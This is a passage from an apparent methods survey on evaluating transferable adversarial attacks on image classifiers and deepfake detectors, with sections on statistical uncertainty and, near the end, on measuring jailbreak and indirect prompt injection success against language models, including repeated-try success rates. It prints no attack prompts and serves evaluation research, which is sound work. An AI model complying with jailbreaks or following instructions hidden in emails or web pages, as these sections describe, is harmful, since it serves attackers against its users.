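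Wang, Zheng and colleagues treat the small perturbation budget as their main test because it limits general damage to the image. They also use targeted attacks, which are harder to explain by such damage, and only seeds that were classified correctly before the attack, which keeps existing errors out of the count. They test transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained models of the same architecture to help separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

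Transfer that remains with a small budget and targeted attacks is less likely to come from general damage to the image. The transfer that disappears was not necessarily caused by damage, because a smaller budget also weakens attacks that exploit a real shared weakness. Random noise at 16/255 would test more directly how much damage alone can do.

#### Curves for two models

A larger budget generally increases transfer success. It can reduce evasive success, because a change that fools only A when it is small may fool both models when it is larger. In the fingerprinting tests of Lukas and colleagues, the larger budget similarly cut conferrability by half.

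An evaluator can therefore draw two different curves for disagreement or evasive success. The first counts a seed if the attack succeeded at any distance up to D, which suits an attack that checks both models as it runs and can stop when it succeeds. The second counts a seed only if the attack succeeds at exactly distance D. This is fairer for a one-model attack, which cannot check when the second model will fail too.

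#### Distance as the score

In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) include distance in the transfer score. They argue that success rates favour robust source models. Fooling a robust model takes a large change, which will also fool most weaker models even if it points in a poor direction.

To remove this advantage, they take only the direction of the change from the source model. They then move the image along that direction until the target makes an error, and record the distance, which doesn't depend on where the attack on the source stopped.

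They compare the result with two other attacks on the same target, a white-box attack and a black-box attack that sees only the target's labels. The area between two success-against-distance curves equals the difference between their average distances, so the score simplifies to:

score = (mean black-box distance − mean transfer distance) / (mean black-box distance − mean white-box distance)

If the average distances are 10 for the black-box attack, 4 for the transfer attack and 1 for the white-box attack, the score is 6/9, or about 0.67. A score of 1 means the transfer attack needs the same average distance as the white-box attack, 0 means it needs the same as the black-box attack, and a negative score means it needs more than the black-box attack.

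Maho and colleagues tested three transfer attacks on 48 ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images that all 48 labelled correctly. They left out sources with the same architecture as the target.

| Attack | Random source | Best source for each image |
|---|---|---|
| DI | −0.16 | 0.52 |
| TAIG | −0.12 | 0.46 |
| DWP | −0.72 | 0.34 |

With a randomly chosen source, all three transfer attacks needed more distance on average than the black-box attack. Transfer looks much less effective by this measure than it usually does by success rate, but the score doesn't include the number of queries. Maho and colleagues ran three black-box attacks with 2,000 queries each and kept the best result for every image, whereas the transfer attack needs only a few queries to find its distance. An attacker who can't send thousands of queries might still prefer a transfer attack with a negative score.

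The score also depends on averages, which a few extreme images can dominate. In one example, a poor source needed a distance of 128.7 (the root-mean-square change per colour value, on the 0-to-255 scale), while the best source needed 6.9. Also reporting the median distance would show whether a bad score reflects most images or only a few.

The same line search could be used for pairwise scores. Moving along one direction gives two distances for each image, the shortest that fools A and the shortest that fools B. Between these distances, only the model with the shorter one is wrong, provided that it doesn't recover as the change grows. A wide gap leaves plenty of room for an evasive attack.

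#### Visibility

Two attacks with the same L∞ budget can differ in how visible their changes are. Zhao and colleagues compared images at a budget of 16/255 using five measures of visual similarity, and almost all the transfer attacks were more visible than PGD by these measures. Some of the apparent progress in transfer may therefore come from using more of the permitted budget. Reporting the mean L2 distance and one perceptual measure alongside the L∞ limit would let readers check for this.

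### Queries and compute

An evaluator should count the work an attack does on both models. For attacks that use gradients, the cost per seed is:

gradients = steps × altered copies per step × models attacked

Running DIVA for 20 steps on two models takes 40 gradients, while running PGD for 20 steps on one model takes 20. For attacks that use queries, sending one image to both models counts as two queries. Gradients and queries should stay in separate columns, because each query to the target may cost the attacker money or risk detection, while an attacker with a private copy can compute gradients for free.

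Many attacks improve transfer by averaging the gradients of several randomly altered copies of the image at each step. Zhao and colleagues found that evaluators often used more copies for newer attacks of this type than for older ones. When adversarial images were transferred from Inception v3 to ResNet-50, the newer attack VT succeeded on 68.62% of images with 20 copies per step, while the older attack DI succeeded on 65.38% with one copy. With 20 copies, DI succeeded on 76.46% and outperformed every later attack of the same type in their comparison.

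Li and colleagues reached a similar result for three attacks, VT, IR and TAIG. For each attack, they built a simple baseline that made the same kind of random changes to the image and computed the same number of gradients per step. All three baselines did better than the corresponding attacks. Most of the improvement seems to come from averaging the gradients rather than from the attacks' new ideas.

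Comparing attacks at the same number of steps can also be unfair. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with momentum, which carry part of each step's direction into the next, transfer best within about 10 steps and can then get worse as they overfit the source. Other types were still improving after 10 steps. Testing at 10 steps therefore favours momentum attacks, and testing at 100 does the reverse, so they recommend plotting transfer against the number of steps.

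#### The baseline under a new method

Researchers often add a new idea to a basic attack such as I-FGSM and report the improvement. That improvement will disappear if the idea is added to a stronger attack that already provides the same benefit. To test this, Li and colleagues searched for the best combination of existing techniques, such as random resizing, shifting, noise and momentum, then added newer methods to both I-FGSM and that combination. The table gives the accuracy of the target models, averaged over ten sources, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

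| Method added | On I-FGSM | On the combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |

NAA lowers accuracy by 19 points when added to I-FGSM but has almost no effect when added to the combination. Adding FIA weakens the combination by about 12 points. Likewise, if a two-model objective beats a plain one-model attack, an evaluator should check whether it also improves a strong one.

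Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only with others of the same type, since an attacker can combine methods of different types. They also ask researchers to report how much compute each attack uses. Their first recommendation works well for ranking ways of improving transfer, but it rules out comparing differential attacks with one-model attacks, which are different types by definition. Comparing those requires the fairer test described earlier, in which both attacks use the same total compute and differ only in their objective.

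Tuning can also make a comparison unfair. Li and colleagues chose each method's settings on 500 images separate from the test seeds, and also tested the attacks on 15 further models that they hadn't used for tuning. Without this separation, an attack with many adjustable settings has more chances to fit the test by luck. An evaluator who tunes DIVA's constant c, for example, should put as much effort into tuning the one-model attacks.

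### Source models

A one-model attack needs a source model, and the choice of source can matter more than the choice of attack. The next table shows four results from Wang, Zheng and colleagues at a budget of 16/255. All the targets are ordinary classifiers. "Robust" means the source was adversarially trained.

| Attack and source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
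| PGD from ordinary ResNet-50 | source | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| OPS from ordinary ResNet-50 | source | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| PGD from robust Swin-B | 79.0% | 68.0% | 71.4% | 95.6% | 78.5% |
| OPS from ordinary ConvNeXt-B | 97.2% | source | 92.8% | 96.6% | 95.5% |

Changing the source model raises PGD's average from 6.2% to 78.5%, which is above the 71.9% that the best specialised attack reaches from the ResNet-50. A study that tested PGD from one source and OPS from the other could therefore rank either attack higher, depending on which source it used for each.

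The 78.5% average covers four targets, while the 71.9% average covers only three. On the same three targets, PGD from the robust Swin-B averages 78.3%, still ahead of 71.9%. But the whole lead comes from the ordinary Swin-B, which has the same architecture as the source. On ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B alone, OPS leads by 74.2% to 69.7%. OPS also improves greatly with a better source, as the last row shows. The results are therefore strong evidence that the source matters, but they only weakly support the claim that PGD can match a specialised attack when both have a good source.

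Maho and colleagues' argument about large changes doesn't fully explain PGD's improvement, since both PGD runs had the same L∞ limit. The pattern of the change probably also matters. Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped the pixels each classifier is most sensitive to. In the robust classifiers, these pixels cluster on the meaningful parts of the picture, while in ordinary classifiers they look like scattered noise. A change aimed at the object is more likely to affect other models.

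#### Matching the source to the target

Most evaluations use only undefended source models. To measure what this omits, Fenaux and colleagues ran their nine attacks from defended and undefended sources against 163 other classifiers. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added on average to the targets' clean error. The defended source is the one with median robustness among the defended models they collected.

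| Images | Source | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Attacks work best when the source and target models are both defended or both undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended source raised error by 4.61 points, while the best from a defended source raised it by 17.19. Fenaux and colleagues therefore estimate that testing with only undefended sources can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. Their estimate for ImageNet is 2.15.

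These factors apply to the error the attack adds. If we include the 12.28% of CIFAR-10 images that the defended models mislabel without an attack, the total error rate rises from 16.89% to 29.47%, a factor of about 1.7. The error is still understated, but the defended models label about 70% of the images correctly even under the strongest of these attacks.

A more robust source model does not reliably produce attacks that transfer better. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten defended CIFAR-10 sources of varying robustness, and the correlation between a source's robustness and its attacks' success on other defended models stayed between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten sources are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

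The ImageNet rows seem to contradict the success of the robust Swin-B against ordinary classifiers, perhaps mainly because the budgets differ by a factor of four. In the tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, PGD from a robust ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. The two studies also used different models, so the budget explanation is uncertain. An evaluator should test candidate sources at the same budget as the final comparison.

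#### Which source to report

The choice of source model can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. When Li and colleagues added FIA and NAA to I-FGSM and ran them from a ResNet-50, FIA was slightly stronger, leaving the targets with 68.5% accuracy compared with 70.3% for NAA. From a ViT-B, NAA was stronger, with target accuracy at 65.0% compared with 76.1% for FIA. NAA was stronger from eight of the ten sources, but many older papers tested only ResNets and similar models, where it would have looked weaker than FIA or at best equal to it.

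Whether to report the average result across sources or the best one depends on the attacker. An attacker who has to pick a source blindly should expect roughly the average result, while one who has many models and can test them will do better. Maho and colleagues measured how much better. Their selection method, FiT, considers how similar a source is to the target, which it estimates with 200 queries to the target. It also considers how well the source's adversarial example works on the attacker's other models, which requires no queries to the target.

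With DI, FiT raised the score from −0.16 for a random source to 0.40, close to the best possible 0.52. The second clue alone gave 0.38, so the queries added little. An evaluator can use the same approach, but should count any queries used to choose the source. Picking the best source after seeing the test results would overstate what an attacker could achieve, so the evaluator should choose it using a separate set of images.

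#### Model versions and saved images

Models with the same name can have different weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used library of image models, has released new ResNet weights that are more robust than the old ones, and they recommend using the new weights. Attacks on "ResNet-50" in two different papers may therefore have targeted models that differ in robustness.

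Wang, Ge and colleagues also found that several studies tested adversarial images with unrounded pixel values. They recommend saving each image to a file before testing it, because a real attacker usually has to send an image file, which stores pixel values as whole levels from 0 to 255. Rounding matters most for small changes. The white-box attacks of Maho and colleagues fooled one model on half the images with an average change of 0.19 of a level. Saving the file would erase a change that small if it were spread evenly over the picture.

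The target's preprocessing can weaken an attack too. Many classifiers resize and crop an image before labelling it, but some evaluations skip these steps. When Li and colleagues included them, the targets' average accuracy under I-FGSM rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. The effect could be larger in a pairwise test, because two models that crop the same picture differently don't receive the same altered pixels. Some of the disagreement between them may then come from the cropping, which the evaluator should check by running both models with the same preprocessing.

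### Reporting checklist

A report of a pairwise comparison should include:

- the rule for choosing seeds, the number before and after filtering, and the clean disagreement
- the scores of unaltered seeds and of random noise at the same distance
- the budget, the stopping rule, and success at several distances
- gradients and queries per seed, counted over both models and including failed runs
- the number of steps and image copies, and the images used for tuning
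- the exact weights and preprocessing of every model, and the format of the saved images
- results from several source models, with at least one adversarially trained source if any target is defended
- the white-box success rate on each source, next to every transfer or disagreement rate

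## Averaging over pairs and stating the uncertainty

Most studies test an attack on several pairs of models and report the average. That average depends on which models are tested. Its sampling error is also larger than it would be for the same number of independent tests, because many of the tests share seeds and models.

### The source-by-target matrix

The full results of a transfer test form a matrix with a row for each source model and a column for each target. Transfer is directional, so n models give n(n − 1) ordered pairs. A differential attack such as DAEGEN gives half as many scores because it treats its two models alike.

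The table shows invented transfer success rates for three models. B is a lightly retrained copy of A.

| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | – | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |

The six rates average 0.30, although none of them is close to 0.30. A row average shows how well a model works as a source, and a column average shows how easily examples from other models fool that model. C is the worst source, with a row average of 0.20 compared with 0.35 for A and B. It is also the hardest target, with a column average of 0.10 compared with 0.40 for A and B.

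If the evaluator leaves out B, only the rates between A and C remain, and the average falls to 0.15. Including the near-copy had doubled the average, although the attack was the same. Near-copies lower a disagreement rate instead, as VGG16 and VGG19 did to Tremba's DSR.

The number of affected pairs grows quickly with the size of a family. If four models in a pool of seven are near-copies of each other, 12 of the 42 ordered pairs lie within that family. One remedy is to treat each family as a single model, by averaging over its members first, and to report transfer within families separately. In the example, this gives 0.15 between families and 0.60 within the family of A and B.

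Separate averages for each type of model can also show patterns that an overall average hides. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models reduced average accuracy to 13.16% on other adversarially trained models, but only to 26.58% on ordinary ones.

A mean works well for comparing attacks on a pool chosen in advance. The owner of a target model can't control which source model an attacker uses, so they also need the worst case. Publishing the full matrix as a data file lets readers calculate either.

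### Worst-case source selection

A deepfake detector labels a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones (network designs), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They altered 2,000 manipulated images to attack each detector, using AutoAttack and CW-EOT with an L∞ budget of 8/255. AutoAttack combines several attacks. CW-EOT is a version of the C&W attack that averages over small rotations, shifts and changes of size, so its success depends less on exact pixel positions.

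Each attack gave results for 3,540 ordered pairs. For attack a, source s and target t, the success rate is:

ASR(a, s → t) = images in C that t labels authentic after the attack / all images in C

This is the transfer success rate, with C as the set of manipulated images that t labelled correctly before the attack.

On average, both attacks fooled their own source on more than 99% of images, but few of the resulting images transferred. Mamede and colleagues therefore calculated an "oracle" score for each target, which counts an image as a success if the version made on any of the other 59 detectors fools the target. The oracle uses the best source for each image, rather than one source for each target.

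A strict version of the oracle excludes any source that has the target's backbone or was trained on all of the target's manipulated training images. This leaves 30 or 40 sources for each target. The table shows success rates averaged over the 60 targets.

| Summary | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over sources | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Strict oracle | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
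| Oracle with all other detectors | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

Many weak sources together can produce a high oracle score. If each of 59 sources independently fooled a target on 7.21% of images, at least one would succeed on about 99% of images. The score depends heavily on the number of sources, so a comparison of two attacks should give both the same number. A random-noise control should also get as many tries per image as the attack.

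An attacker can't know in advance which version of an image will work, so to match the oracle for both attacks, they might have to submit up to 118 versions of each image, or 60 to 80 under the strict rule. Mamede and colleagues therefore describe the scores as upper bounds, not as what an attacker should expect without feedback from the target. The success rate of the best single source for each target would be a less extreme summary, since it requires only one choice per target.

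Even so, the strict result is good evidence that low average transfer does not make a target robust. It may apply less well to stronger detectors. Most of the 60 detectors were trained on only one type of manipulation, while the attacked images covered four. Their average AUC, the chance of ranking a random fake above a random authentic image, was 75.3% on one mixed test set and 62.6% on another. Some of their correct answers may have been marginal enough for a small change to overturn.

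The matrix also shows that the mix of models can favour one attack. Among pairs that were alike in other respects, Mamede and colleagues found that sharing a backbone raised transfer by 22.3 percentage points for AutoAttack and 13.5 for CW-EOT. Sharing the kind of pretraining raised it by 9.4 points for AutoAttack and 21.3 for CW-EOT. A pool in which many detectors share a backbone would therefore raise AutoAttack's transfer more than CW-EOT's.

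### The sampling error of two published scores

In the DAEGEN experiment, Tremba's DSR was 0.769 and Simba's was 0.731. Each score is an average over 20 ordered pairs of models, with a nominal 100 seeds per pair. Whether the gap of 0.038 could be due to chance depends on how many of the nominal 2,000 results behind each score are effectively independent.

The standard error measures how far a rate typically varies from one random sample to another. For a success rate p from N independent trials, it is:

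standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

To get the standard error of the difference between two independent rates, we add the squares of their standard errors and take the square root. Researchers conventionally call a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors significant at the 5% level.

With 2,000 independent trials per attack, the standard errors are 0.0094 for Tremba and 0.0099 for Simba, and the standard error of the difference is 0.0137. The gap is then about 2.8 standard errors, which would be strong evidence that Tremba scores higher.

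But all the pairs use the same 100 seeds. If each seed gave the same result on every pair, there would be only 100 independent trials per attack. The standard error of the difference would then be 0.061, and the gap would be only about 0.6 standard errors. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

For cases in between, let r be the average correlation between one seed's results on different pairs. Then:

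effective number of trials = 2,000 / (1 + 19r)

With a correlation of 0.2, there are about 417 effective trials and the gap is 1.3 standard errors. The gap falls below 1.96 standard errors at any correlation above about 0.05. The real correlation is probably higher than 0.05, because a one-model attack makes one image per source and seed, and the evaluator shows that same image to all four other models.

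The calculation also treats the two attacks as independent, although they started from the same seeds. If they tend to fail on the same seeds, the calculation overstates the uncertainty in their difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that comparing language models question by question typically gives about half the variance of an unpaired comparison. A similar reduction here would raise the difference from 1.3 to 1.8 standard errors.

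Therefore, 0.6 and 2.8 are not strict limits. The true value probably lies between them, but calculating it requires the result for every seed, and Matos Júnior and colleagues report only the totals.

The standard error formula is also unreliable for small samples, especially when the success rate is near 0 or 1. For DAEGEN's perfect scores it gives a standard error of zero, yet an attack with a true success rate of 97% would succeed on all 100 seeds about 5% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against these error bars with fewer than a few hundred test items.

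### McNemar's test for two attacks on the same seeds

McNemar's test compares two attacks on one pair of models, using the same seeds for both. It ignores seeds on which both attacks succeed or both fail, because those don't favour either attack. If the attacks are equally good, each remaining seed is equally likely to favour one or the other. With u seeds on which only attack U succeeds and v on which only attack V succeeds, the test statistic is:

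z = (u − v) / √(u + v)

Suppose attack U succeeds on 80 of 100 seeds and attack V on 70. The table shows two ways this could happen. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the attacks were equally good.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 66 | 56 |
| Only U succeeds | 14 | 24 |
| Only V succeeds | 4 | 14 |
| Both fail | 16 | 6 |
| z | 2.36 | 1.62 |
| p-value | 0.018 | 0.10 |

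The gap is significant in the first case but not in the second, although the success rates are the same in both cases. An unpaired test uses only those rates, so it gives z = 1.64 both times. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) also prefers McNemar's test to an unpaired test for comparing two classifiers.

The formula for z is an approximation. An exact version of the test calculates the p-value by treating each of the u + v seeds as a fair coin toss. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from this exact p-value. In the first case, the exact p-value is 0.031 and the mid-p value is 0.019.

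*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the false-alarm rates of versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 matched pairs. The mid-p version never exceeded the nominal 5% rate. The approximate version exceeded it in 29% of scenarios, but never rose above 5.4%. The exact version was so conservative that it often missed real differences. The mid-p version is therefore a good choice for 100 seeds.

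McNemar's test covers only one pair of models at a time. Adding the counts from 20 pairs would again treat 2,000 results as independent. For each seed, an evaluator can instead calculate the share of pairs on which each attack succeeds and subtract one share from the other. This gives 100 differences, one per seed. The standard error of their average is their standard deviation divided by √100.

This still assumes that the seeds are independent, but frames from one driving video are not. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations in which questions came in related groups of 8 to 24. Correct standard errors were on average 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as those that ignored the groups.

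### Resampling seeds and models

Averaging by seed shows how much a result might change with new images, but not with new models. That is enough for an engineer who cares only about one model and its compressed copy. A claim that one attack is generally better than another also has to account for how the result might change with other models, which a bootstrap can estimate.

A bootstrap draws a new sample at random from the observed data, recalculates the result and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. For a comparison of two attacks, the evaluator can:

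1. Draw as many seeds as the study used, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw as many models as the study used, also with replacement.
3. Rebuild both attacks' matrices from these seeds and models, and calculate the difference between their average scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps about 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

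Both attacks must use the same draws so that the comparison stays paired. If the pool contains models that are near-copies of each other, the evaluator should draw whole families instead of single models.

In step 2, the evaluator draws models, not pairs, because pairs that share a model are not independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) resampled models for this reason. Its 38 language models formed 703 pairs, and each model appeared in 37 of them.

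Ignoring the overlap between pairs can make error bars far too narrow. In one simulation in *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023), 95% intervals that treated pairs as independent contained the true value only 42% of the time with 50 units and 29% with 200. Resampling the units raised coverage to 90–94%.

When a draw includes the same model twice, some cells in the new matrix pair that model with itself. With five models, this affects four of the 20 ordered pairs on average. These cells would mix white-box results into a transfer rate and add false agreements to a disagreement rate. The evaluator can drop them or fill them with random values from the real pairs, a method described in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023).

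An experiment on language models shows why both the models and the test items need resampling. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of reducing gender bias, with 25 training runs of each and a test covering 60 occupations. Resampling only the training runs gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so chance could explain the apparently strong result.

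No bootstrap is exact for data of this kind, as Owen (2007) explains in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*. Resampling rows and columns separately tends to overstate the variance slightly, which is safer than the large understatement from resampling single cells. The overstatement can be larger if the evaluator resamples sources, targets and seeds separately. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) describes an extreme case in which the estimated variance is about seven times too high, which makes the error bars about 2.6 times too wide.

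#### Leaving out one model at a time

The jackknife is a simpler check that needs only the published matrix. The evaluator removes one model as both source and target, recalculates the result, and repeats this for every model. The table shows the results for Tremba's lead over Simba, calculated from the 20 scores that Matos Júnior and colleagues report for each attack.

| Model left out | Tremba's lead in DSR, percentage points |
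|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 2.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.7 |
| ResNet34 | 4.1 |
| VGG16 | 6.3 |
| VGG19 | 5.2 |

Most of the lead depends on MobileNetV2. For G models, the jackknife standard error is:

standard error = √((G − 1)/G · sum of squared deviations of the G results from their average)

The standard error here is 4.0 points, slightly more than Tremba's lead of 3.8. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but these results clearly don't establish that Tremba would score higher than Simba on a new set of classifiers.

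Mamede and colleagues used the same method on their 60 detectors. CW-EOT's average transfer was 12.3 points higher than AutoAttack's, with a 95% interval from 9.4 to 15.2, which implies a standard error of about 1.5 points. Treating their millions of results as independent would have given a standard error below 0.1. Their interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of detectors but not images, which stayed the same throughout. They also trained each kind of detector only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

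### Correcting for many comparisons

Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. Comparing every pair of four attacks takes six tests, and comparing every pair of six attacks takes 15. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes with four equally good language models, at least one of the six uncorrected tests found a significant difference 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is below the one before it to match. If the mid-p value of 0.019 from the McNemar example were the smallest of six, Holm's method would raise it to about 0.12, and the difference would no longer be significant.

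Mandujano Reyes also compared six real language models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction, and three remained significant with either correction method.

The correction should cover every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the main results. Mamede and colleagues applied Holm's method to all 19 of their tests, six of which appear only in their supplement. One of those six compared how well AutoAttack transfers in each direction between transformers and convolutional networks. Transfer from transformers to convolutional networks was 2.3 points lower than the reverse, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.5 points. Without the correction, this difference would have counted as significant, but the corrected p-value was 0.28.

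## Applying pairwise scores to language models

An image classifier normally gives the same label each time it is run on the same image, and two labels are easy to compare. Language models, by contrast, usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Two answers also nearly always differ in wording, even when both are refusals, so if different wording counted as disagreement, almost every attack would score close to 1.

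### From texts to verdicts

Evaluators compare verdicts on the models' responses instead of comparing the text. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads each response and decides whether the attack succeeded. One common attack is the jailbreak, a prompt altered to get past a model's safety training. It succeeds if the model complies with a harmful request. The unaltered request is the seed, and the altered prompt corresponds to the adversarial example. Another common attack is the indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page. It succeeds if an AI agent reads and follows them.

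Two models disagree on a prompt if the judge records a successful attack on one and a failed attack on the other. Clean-correct seeds are requests that both models refuse when no attack is applied. The evaluator needs several responses to each request, because a single refusal may be due to chance.

As with classifiers, separate success rates for two models only set limits on how often their results differ. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, an open-weight language model, with compressed copies of it. The original refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, and a 4-bit copy did so for 88.5%. Given only these rates, the two versions could have received different verdicts on anywhere from 0.4% to 22.6% of the requests. Some of that disagreement would appear even between two runs of the same version.

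### A model's disagreement with itself

Suppose an attack prompt succeeds against a model with probability p, and the evaluator collects two independent responses. The verdicts differ if the first response is a success and the second a failure, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which is equally likely. The total is:

self-disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.3, self-disagreement is 0.42, so an evaluator who took one response from each of two identical models would find that they disagree on 42% of such prompts. Self-disagreement peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5 and is zero only if the attack always succeeds or always fails.

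For two models with success probabilities p and q, the disagreement rate is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = (p − q)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

The last two terms add up to the models' average self-disagreement rate. Subtracting that average leaves (p − q)², which is zero when the models are equally likely to fail on the prompt.

| Success probability on A | Success probability on B | Disagreement | Average self-disagreement | Difference |
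|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

Like plain disagreement, the corrected score doesn't show which model fails more often.

The subtraction has to use each prompt's own probability. If every prompt succeeds 30% of the time, average self-disagreement is 0.42. If half the prompts never succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time, the overall success rate is still 30%, but average self-disagreement is only 0.24. The evaluator therefore needs at least two responses per model to each prompt, and preferably more. With k successes in m responses, the share of response pairs with different verdicts is:

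2k(m − k) / (m(m − 1))

Three successes in ten responses give an estimate of 0.47. Substituting 3/10 for p in 2p(1 − p) gives 0.42. This method's estimates are slightly too low on average because it also pairs each response with itself.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often verdicts change when a model receives the same request repeatedly. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, with no jailbreak added. (Temperature sets how random the choice of words is.) The judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one verdict. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, verdicts changed on 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to small calculation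 differences on the graphics processors and to inconsistent judging.

These flip rates are higher than self-disagreement because each extra response is another chance for the verdict to change. A prompt with a 10% success rate has a self-disagreement of 18%, but 20 responses to it would include both verdicts 88% of the time. At temperature 1, Llama 3.1 8B's responses received mixed verdicts on 23.6% of requests over five responses. Together with the average share of responses that matched the most common verdict, this implies that two responses to the same request would receive different verdicts about 12% of the time. A pairwise test with one response per model should therefore show about 12% disagreement between this model and an exact copy of itself.

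A less demanding check is to run one configuration twice and measure how much the score changes. *CounterSteer* (2026) reports this check for a transfer rate. Removing two layers of protective instructions from 256 test cases raised the rate from 0.070 to 0.254, about nine times the estimated noise between identical runs.

### One try or many

If a model's responses vary, an attacker can try again, so the success rate depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons ignore this. They say success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure those quantities validly. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

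Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B, a language model from Meta. Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. For Generation Exploitation, the evaluators drew 392 responses to each request, had a scoring model pick the most promising one, and judged that. For GCG, they judged a single response. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

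1 − (1 − p)^K

With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 therefore doesn't show which method is stronger. A closer comparison would also give GCG 392 tries per request and count the request as a success if any try worked.

Two attacks can have the same one-shot rate, which counts one response per request, but different best-of-many rates. Suppose one attack always succeeds on 20 of 100 requests and never on the other 80. Its one-shot and best-of-49 rates are both 0.20. An attack with a 20% chance of success on every request also has a one-shot rate of 0.20, but its best-of-49 rate is almost 1.

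Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B and 13B. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 sampling settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small value on others, which is enough for one of 49 tries to succeed.

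Papers also use "Top-1" for different scores. Suppose one attack template always works on the first 50 of 100 requests and never on the rest, while another always works on the last 50 and never on the first 50. Top-1 is 0.50 if it means the success rate of the best single template, but 1 if it means the share of requests on which at least one template works.

#### Repeating the plain request

The natural baseline for an attack scored by its best result in many tries is to send the unmodified request just as many times. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods. For 83% of the requests, at least one of Llama 2 7B's 50 responses at temperature 2 was judged harmful. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so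 the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give good reason to doubt that most of those jailbreaks did better than repeating the unmodified request.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 0.83 is not an estimate for current models. Many of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one asking how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category. In the earlier study, Llama 2 7B "failed" on 31% of the requests at the first try. Part of the 0.83 therefore comes from the model answering questions it had no reason to refuse.

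#### Recent models

The number of attempts also matters for newer models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives success rates for indirect prompt injection after 1 and 15 attempts. The last column shows what the 15-attempt rate would be if each attempt succeeded independently with the same probability.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 independent attempts |
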